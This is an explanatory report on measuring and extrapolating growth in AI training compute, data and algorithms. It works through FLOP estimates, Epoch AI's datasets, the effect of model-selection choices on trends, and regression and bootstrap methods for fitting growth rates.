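# Extrapolating compute, data and algorithmic trends in machine learning

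## The three trends and the arithmetic of growth

Trend extrapolation in machine learning means measuring how fast the inputs to AI systems have grown, fitting a line to the measurements and extending it. Forecasters usually work with three inputs: the computation used to train a model ("compute"), the data the model learns from, and the algorithms that turn compute and data into a working system. Much of the public record comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that has tracked AI development since 2021. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950, according to its *AI scaling* page.

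Training compute is an attractive basis for forecasting AI capabilities because it can be measured and has grown at a fairly steady rate. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", though the best available predictor could still be a poor one.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The arithmetic this requires is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run, excluding experiments and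 failed runs unless otherwise stated.

FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, so calculating the size of a training run from its speed also requires its duration. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, performs roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, the one behind xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. People often confuse the two units, and the spelling "FLOPS", which can stand for either, adds to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, gives training compute in operations per second in one footnote.

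Text data is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word. More tokens, and more varied ones, give a model more patterns to learn from; with too few, a large model tends to memorise its examples. The model has to process every token, so doubling the text at a fixed model size roughly doubles the compute needed. A larger model also needs more arithmetic per token. A developer with ten times the compute therefore has to decide how much of it to use for a larger model and how much for more text.

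Algorithms include the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and much of the work of choosing and ordering the data. Epoch AI explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress by how little training compute a fixed level of performance requires.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, traditionally much the larger phase, the model learns to predict its data. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes what the model does with its knowledge, including reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. The division has mattered more since September 2024, when "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived. These models use more reinforcement learning in post-training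 and more compute to answer each question. Training totals don't include the compute used to answer questions, which is called inference compute.

A scaling law, finally, is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute.

### Growth rates and their units

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If a bar chart with a linear scale showed Grok 4's training compute as a bar 10 centimetres tall, GPT-4's bar would be 4 millimetres tall and GPT-3's would be 0.06 millimetres, thinner than a pencil line.

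Charts of these trends therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the distance from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is the same as from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line, and the slope of the line is its growth rate. Large errors look small on this axis. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two appears barely off the line, even though the error could mean paying for two data centres instead of one.

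Writers quote the slope in three units. The plainest is the growth factor per year, here called *g*. The second is orders of magnitude a year, OOM for short, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The third is the doubling time. The conversions are:

- OOM a year = log₁₀ *g*
- doubling time in years = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g*, which is 0.301 ÷ (OOM a year)
- total growth over *t* years = *g*ᵗ

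Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of current rates, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so that is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Dividing 0.301, the logarithm of 2, by 0.699 gives a doubling time of 0.431 years, or 5.2 months. Percentage growth is the growth factor minus one, so a factor of 1.49 a year is growth of 49%, and a factor of 5 is growth of 400%, not 500%.

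With these formulas, anyone can project GPT-4's training compute from GPT-3's by hand. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 2.8 years after GPT-3's release in late May 2020. At 5× a year, compute grows over that period by 5 to the power 2.8, or about 90×, which takes GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.7 × 10²⁵. At 4× a year, it grows about 48×, to 1.5 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. This is more a check on the arithmetic than a successful forecast, because the 4–5× rate came from data that already included GPT-4. Epoch AI found that data from before GPT-3 would have suggested rates anywhere from 3× to 7× a year. Over the same 2.8 years, projections at those two rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

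Compounding turns a small uncertainty in a growth rate into a large one. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× for its current figure of 5× per year. Over five years, that range becomes about 1,000-fold to nearly 7,800-fold growth, with 3,125-fold at the central rate.

When one quantity is the product of two others, their growth factors multiply and their OOMs add. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5× a year and the performance a dollar of chips buys rises 1.49× a year. Compute should therefore grow by about 5.2× a year (0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71 OOM), which is close to the measured 5×. The agreement is partly luck, since the price series starts in 2023 and the compute series in 2020, but a large mismatch would need explaining.

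The same rule gives "effective compute", which many forecasts rely on. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year. Then 5× annual growth in training compute would be 10× annual growth in effective compute.

### The current rates

These are the rates on the dashboard as Epoch AI updated it on 5 November 2026.

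| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time | OOM a year | Period of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 | since 2020 |
| New chip capacity (computing power of AI chips sold per quarter) | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | since 2023 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 14 points | none | none | since September 2024 |

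"Frontier" in the top row means the five largest models by training compute at the time of release. Their compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. This is consistent with a rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, at which 10,000-fold growth takes 5.7 years.

The chip capacity row measures the flow of new hardware, much of which will serve users and never be used for training. Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, based on their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The growth factor for new capacity is half that of the largest training runs. The runs can grow faster than capacity for a while by using a bigger share of the chips or by lasting longer.

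Performance per dollar has the least steady history of the three hardware trends. The 49% average, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, comes from only twelve quarters of sales. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A line fitted in the summer of 2024 would have suggested that progress had almost stopped. The series also uses the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and real workloads can fall well short of those.

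The bottom row is the only one about results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a model at 150 is 15% more capable than one at 130, or to ask how long capability takes to double. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models, about seven-tenths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, compared with 6 points a year for the models before them. The 14 should be treated as tentative, given Epoch AI's own earlier analysis. Several curves fitted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate, and one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

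The dashboard has no growth rate for either data or algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can track chips through sales figures and company accounts, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that also differ in many other ways.

### From past inputs to real abilities

The measured trends describe past inputs well. Projecting from them what AI will be able to do requires three inferences: from past inputs to future inputs, from future inputs to test performance, and from test performance to abilities in the world. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

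Forecasts that extend past growth in inputs can be wrong because growth rates change. Quarterly additions of chip capacity grew about 6× in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5× a year since. A forecaster who extended the 2023 pace for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth in quarterly additions, while the later rate gives about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

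Grok 4 is the largest known training run, but it did not take the top score on Epoch AI's index. It scores 146.9, while OpenAI's o3-pro, which came out a month earlier, scores 147.5. Each score lies inside the other's 90% range, so the two models are better described as level. OpenAI has not published o3-pro's training compute, so Grok 4 may not have had the larger run of the two. Still, record known compute did not produce a visible lead. It is therefore useful to distinguish a "frontier model", defined by its training compute, from the "most capable model", defined by its results.

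Forecasts can also underestimate capability. Capability scores began rising more than twice as fast in late 2024, while Epoch AI's dashboard still describes training compute since 2020 with a single trend of 5× per year. Even a forecaster who predicted training compute exactly would therefore have underestimated capability. Heavier reinforcement learning, more compute used when answering, and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects.

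A test score is evidence of an ability only if the test measures that ability. Sarma and colleagues list the usual reasons it may not: test questions leak into the training data, developers tune their models to the most closely watched tests, or the test never measured the skill it is named after. Scores also reveal little about further progress once they are near the ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, scores rose from about 44% with GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, while human experts score about 90%.

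If each of these steps has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. The steps are surely not independent, and a failed step can make the conclusion too cautious as easily as too bold, but the calculation shows that even a very good compute series can justify little confidence in the final claim on its own.

Economic effects come later still. Sarma and colleagues cite studies which found that productivity gains from electrifying American factories trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. They add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that lag is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

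### Who makes these projections, and why

Besides Epoch AI, the regular producers of these extrapolations include METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves, and the builders of "compute-centric" models. The best known of these models is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which forecasts when training compute will reach levels derived from estimates of the computation in a human brain. Sarma and colleagues say the people who use such work include government officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research.

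Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, with agreed triggers for reconsidering, rather than optimise around a single date. That advice suits governments better than companies building data centres, which have to choose a size before they know how fast training compute will grow. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 29-fold at 5× a year, but 18-fold at 4× a year.

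## Measuring training compute and choosing which models to count

Few developers publish the training compute of their models, so most points on a compute chart are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders can count the operations required to train the model or work out how many operations the chips performed. Both methods depend on facts that leading companies increasingly do not disclose. Even with perfect estimates, whoever makes the chart must decide what counts as training and which models to include.

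### Counting operations in the model

For a language model, the first method comes down to one formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeated text each time it is processed.

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. For every layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the preceding layer needs the second result. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters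 adds little, since developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats the formula as a heuristic that has worked reasonably well in practice.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10²³.

The shortcut is less reliable for small models. The original Transformer, Google's 2017 translation model, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, adds up the layers one by one and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. About 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without these parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. The correction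 hardly matters for GPT-3, where such tables hold less than 1% of the parameters.

Sparse models need a much bigger correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. All the parameters take up memory, but each token uses only the active ones, those it passes through, so N must be the active count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Epoch AI records 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, which corresponds to training 22 billion parameters on about 36 trillion tokens. Using the total count by mistake would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eleven times as much, and would wrongly place the model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act.

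### Working from the chips

The second method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' stated peak speed that a training run achieves. It is low because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical of large distributed runs. Reported figures range from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

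Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has enough documentation for both methods, and Epoch AI's *Records* applies them. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 6.19 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens, so 6 × N × D gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 9% higher. The two estimates would agree at a utilisation of 43.5%.

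The close match makes the chip method look more accurate than it is, because the share of the chips' capacity that went into useful training, 40%, was a guess. A guess of 30% would have produced 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and 50% would have produced 9.7 × 10²³. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. Only 63 of the 3,731 models in its database have a figure for this share.

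Peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips work faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, took one week to train on one Nvidia V100, but its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. These omissions alone make its training compute uncertain by a factor of four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that every operation count equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI also counts this way. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore record more training compute from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise. The Forum excludes recomputation, where chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. An estimate based on the chips' measured throughput would include that work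 and be too high.

### How wrong the estimates are

Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", which correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. When compute grows 5× a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 equals more than two years. Grok 4's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is speculative, so its range runs from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸. GPT-5's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ is also speculative, with a range from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷. Because the ranges overlap, they alone can't establish which model took more compute.

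Epoch AI's confidence labels aren't entirely consistent. Its guide gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, but its table of capability scores marks GPT-4 as "Likely".

Regulators ask for more precision. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act describe both methods. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press report, gives the permitted error as 30%. Developers can estimate compute that accurately from their own logs, but outsiders usually can't.

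Errors that grow over time distort a trend more than errors that scatter evenly around the truth, which partly cancel. If the records were complete in 2020 but missed half of the compute in 2025, a true growth rate of 5× a year would look like about 4.4×. Secrecy and new training methods could both cause errors that grow over time.

### Models with no disclosed figures

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the largest systems. Without these figures, neither method can be used. Secondhand reports sometimes provide substitutes. Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate, for example, relies on reports that gave a rough idea of the hardware and the length of the run.

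Epoch AI also infers undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using many models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate the compute that would explain the other model's scores. It checks the result by leaving out some of the scores, and combines it with what it knows about the developer's chips. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI marks such entries so that users can remove them.

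The bigger worry is that developers differ in how much performance they get from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, but the differences can be very large. In its table of capability scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 148.2 points with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 has 147.4 points with 86 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and both compute figures are uncertain, but with a gap that size, a score alone is weak evidence of how much compute a model used.

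Reasoning training makes it even harder to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, probably with less than 10% more training compute. An estimate based on a curve fitted to older models would have been far too high for o1-high.

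A company's total computing capacity at least limits how large its training runs can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that research and training used about half of its compute that year. If OpenAI had devoted that entire half to one 90-day run at 30% utilisation, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real runs are presumably much smaller.

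Epoch AI has published no training compute estimate for many leading models of 2026. Its table of capability scores, whose newest entry dates from May 2026, leaves the compute column blank for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Even some models with public weights, such as Kimi K2.6, have no figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) states in a note that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. The headline growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 is therefore much better supported for the period up to early 2025 than for the period since.

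### What belongs in the total

Counting only the final training run leaves out most of what developers spend on R&D compute, including experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. To estimate what these two companies spent on final runs, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of released models into chip-hours and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

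MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to 12.2% without it. The shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% share of spending would be about 17.5% of the FLOP.

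Extrapolation depends more on whether the share of a company's compute used for final training runs is stable than on how large it is. If a company moves chips from experiments to its final run, its training compute jumps even though it has acquired no new capacity. Data from three companies, each measured over a single period, are not enough to tell whether this is happening.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches from training compute because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. This rule is reasonable for comparing finished models but works less well for forecasting how much compute progress will require, because developers learn from failed experiments how to set up the successful run. The Forum's members also have a stake in the rule, since compute thresholds would apply to them.

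Reinforcement learning used to account for very little training compute. According to Epoch AI's article on compute policy, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Epoch AI adds the compute from the two phases together without weighting them.

The 6 in the formula doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The model first generates its attempts, which takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The developer may then train on only some of them. If it trains on a quarter, the total is 2 + 6 ÷ 4 = 3.5 FLOP per parameter per generated token. Estimating compute from the chips isn't much more reliable, because utilisation is low and poorly known. Denain and Wu give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

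Training a model can also rely on compute used by other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", as Meta's smaller Llama 4 models did with Behemoth. Developers also train models on text that another model has written. Producing such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, which Epoch AI regards as an extreme case. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Epoch AI's totals leave it out.

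Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student would count the same FLOP several times. Leaving it out understates the compute used to produce the students, and if the developer never releases the teacher, that compute may not be recorded anywhere. It would be best to record compute in two columns, one for the model's own training and one for the training of the models it learned from. A forecaster interested only in the largest runs does not need the second column, provided the teachers have their own entries.

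### Which models go on the chart

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 systems, which grew into Epoch AI's database. They also tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed so badly. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that the doubling time since 2018 was more than two years. He relied heavily on a comparison between GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that was the largest of 2017. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute.

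Epoch AI's broadest selection for trend work is its set of notable models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria, and a model needs to meet only one:

- more than 5,000 citations
- training costs above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best result at the time on a recognised task
- comparable historical significance
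- similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

This set of notable models describes the field as a whole, including small but influential academic models, so its trend can differ from that of the largest runs. Citations take years to accumulate, so new models qualify mostly on other criteria. One is training cost, which is nearly the same as the quantity plotted. As more models qualify because they were expensive, the recent end of the trend can tilt upward. The criteria have changed too, since the citation threshold used to be 1,000, and an Epoch AI FAQ still listed that number in July 2026. Missing data also shrinks the set. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models (2024)* began with 796 notable models and kept 276 after requiring a compute estimate and a release date between October 2015 and the end of 2023.

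A running top N keeps only models that ranked among the N largest at release. This is closest to what most forecasters want to know, and it prevents small models from lowering the trend line. Epoch AI used the top 10 in its 2024 study, after finding that the growth rate was fairly stable across every N from 1 to 20. It now uses the top 5, although some of its pages still give 10. But the first N models in the series qualify however small they are. Among recent models, when the largest closed ones have no compute estimate, smaller open ones take their places and growth appears to slow.

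The trend also depends on whether models are filtered by type before or after they are ranked. Until about 2020, the largest language models were much smaller than the largest models overall. A ranking of language models alone therefore includes several years in which they were catching up, and it gives a faster trend than a ranking of all models would. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI first took the top 10 models in each region, then kept only the language and multimodal models.

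The strictest selection includes only record setters, the models that used more training compute than every earlier model. This leaves very few data points and favours overestimates, because a model whose compute is estimated too high is more likely to count as a record and may then hide the true records that follow.

Fitting a trend to one company's models avoids mixing different strategies, but it leaves few models and wide uncertainty intervals. A single product decision, such as OpenAI's apparent choice to use less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, can also shift the trend.

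Outliers are a problem under any of these rules. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their compute to simulate games, and Epoch AI found that including them noticeably changed the recent frontier trend. Sevilla and colleagues put very large models in a separate group. They made the split by intuition, justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold, and said they weren't confident in it.

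### A checklist for judging a dataset

- Find the definition of compute. Check whether it includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models, and whether it stayed the same over the whole period.
- Look up the method and confidence label for the largest and newest models, since these have the most influence on a projection.
- Count the models without an estimate, and see whether they are mostly recent, large or closed.
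- For mixture-of-experts models, make sure the estimate uses active parameters.
- Check the units. Some authors count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, and their totals need doubling.
- Write down the selection rule, the value of N, the order of the filters and the date of the copy.
- Remove the one or two most extreme models and see whether the trend survives.
- Before comparing compute with test scores, drop every compute estimate that came from test scores.

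## Fitting a growth rate and stating its uncertainty

A forecaster can estimate a growth rate from a list of models with release dates and compute estimates by log-linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The fit is routine, but researchers have drawn very different rates from much the same data, and the uncertainty they quote for a rate is much smaller than the uncertainty of a forecast that uses it.

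### Log-linear regression

The equation of the line is:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude a year. The standard method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Finding the slope takes four steps:

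1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each compute estimate.
2. Work out the average date and the average logarithm.
3. For each model, multiply its distance from the average date by its distance from the average logarithm, and add up the products.
4. Divide that total by the sum of the squared distances from the average date.

Five well-known language models, with compute estimates from Epoch AI, are enough for an illustration.

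| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ | Value on the fitted line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 23.93 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25.30 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

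The products add up to 4.89 and the squares to 7.35, so the slope is 0.67 orders of magnitude a year. Compute therefore grew along the line by a factor of ten to that power, or 4.6×, each year. This is an average over the period and describes any one year poorly. For example, GPT-4 used eight times as much compute as PaLM, which came out eleven months earlier.

Taking logarithms keeps the largest models from dominating the fit. In plain FLOP, a 50% error on Gemini Ultra would be 80 times GPT-3's entire training compute. Models at the two ends of the period still affect the slope more than those in the middle, because step 4 squares each model's distance from the mean date. GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra account for 85% of the sum of those squares, so an error in either estimate changes the slope far more than an error in PaLM's.

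### Three doubling times from one record

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition model to an October 2017 Go-playing system that used 300,000 times as much compute, which is about 18 doublings in five years. They favoured well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate the compute within a factor of 2 to 3. Even if the first and last estimates were each wrong by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, the doubling time between them would only change to 2.8 or 4.0 months.

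Three years later, Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which he estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

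Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 93 models released between September 2012 and February 2022. To try to reproduce OpenAI's result, they repeated the fit on only the 31 models from the period it covered and got 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's figure was therefore a fair description of its own period, but it would have been a mistake to assume the rate was constant.

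For the years after 2017, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole decade is longer than for either part of it because the fitted line drops between the two parts. The fit for the earlier years ends near 10²¹ FLOP, while the fit for the later years starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, about 20 times lower, so a single line through both groups has to be flatter than either separate line. The later sample probably contained a larger share of ordinary-sized models, since developers hadn't cut their compute by a factor of 20.

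Sevilla and colleagues' explanation is that OpenAI mixed ordinary models with a few very expensive ones that companies began to fund in late 2015. Among the expensive models alone, compute doubled every 8.7 months after 2017. Lyzhov saw an even more severe slowdown because he compared only the largest runs over a short period.

OpenAI's result, like Lyzhov's, depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's table of models since 2010 lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. It isn't clear whether the lower figure is a correction, a narrower definition or an error. If it is right, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, so growth sped up rather than slowing down as Lyzhov found.

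### How the rate depends on the start and the selection

The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute also affects the growth rate up to the present. Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,500 times the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Over seven and three-quarter years, that is growth of 2.7× a year. Growth since GPT-3 (May 2020), which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, is 4.3× a year. Over five years, projections at these two rates differ by a factor of ten. With the lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, growth since 2017 would be 5.7× a year, faster than growth since GPT-3.

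Fitting a line to many models makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, but the choice of models still matters. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted single lines to several selections from its database:

| Selection | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | 5.0 months |
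| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× | 3.7 months |

None of these intervals overlap. Each covers the uncertainty in the line fitted to one selection of models, and the differences between selections are larger. The rate for language models is high partly because they were catching up from a low base. When Epoch AI let the slope change within the period, it got lower recent rates for the top 10 and for the largest language models.

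Short periods and small samples give much wider intervals. For notable models released after February 2022, the rate was 4.4×, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. For OpenAI's main GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9×, with an interval of 4× to 63×, based on five data points. Epoch AI describes some of these as 80% intervals in one part of its appendix and as 90% intervals in another.

### Bootstrapping

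Epoch AI and Sevilla et al. both compute their intervals by bootstrapping, which treats the dataset as a stand-in for all the models that might have been in it. A computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the new dataset, records the slope, and repeats the procedure, typically 1,000 times. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recorded slopes.

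The estimated growth rate for the five models in the example varies between redraws. A sample with GPT-3 twice, GPT-4 twice and PaLM once gives 4.3× a year. A sample that leaves out GPT-3 and has Megatron-Turing NLG twice and the other three models once each gives 7.1×. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a slope gives a 90% interval of 2.9× to 7.3× for these five models.

Resampling the models doesn't account for errors in their compute estimates, so Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every estimate by a random number between one half and two in each round. This accounts for independent errors, but it can't correct for errors that bias the estimates in the same direction, such as those caused by developers disclosing less about their compute. A bootstrap also can't show whether the trend will continue, because it only resamples past models.

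Intervals for doubling times are also hard to interpret when the slope could be zero or negative. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 4.5 months with a 95% interval from minus 4.1 to 35.5 months. Some of the redrawn datasets had a falling trend, which gives a negative doubling time. A slope close to zero gives a very long doubling time, so the ends of such an interval have no sensible order. It is better to state the interval for the slope and convert it only when it lies well above zero.

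### Why the slope's interval is too narrow for a forecast

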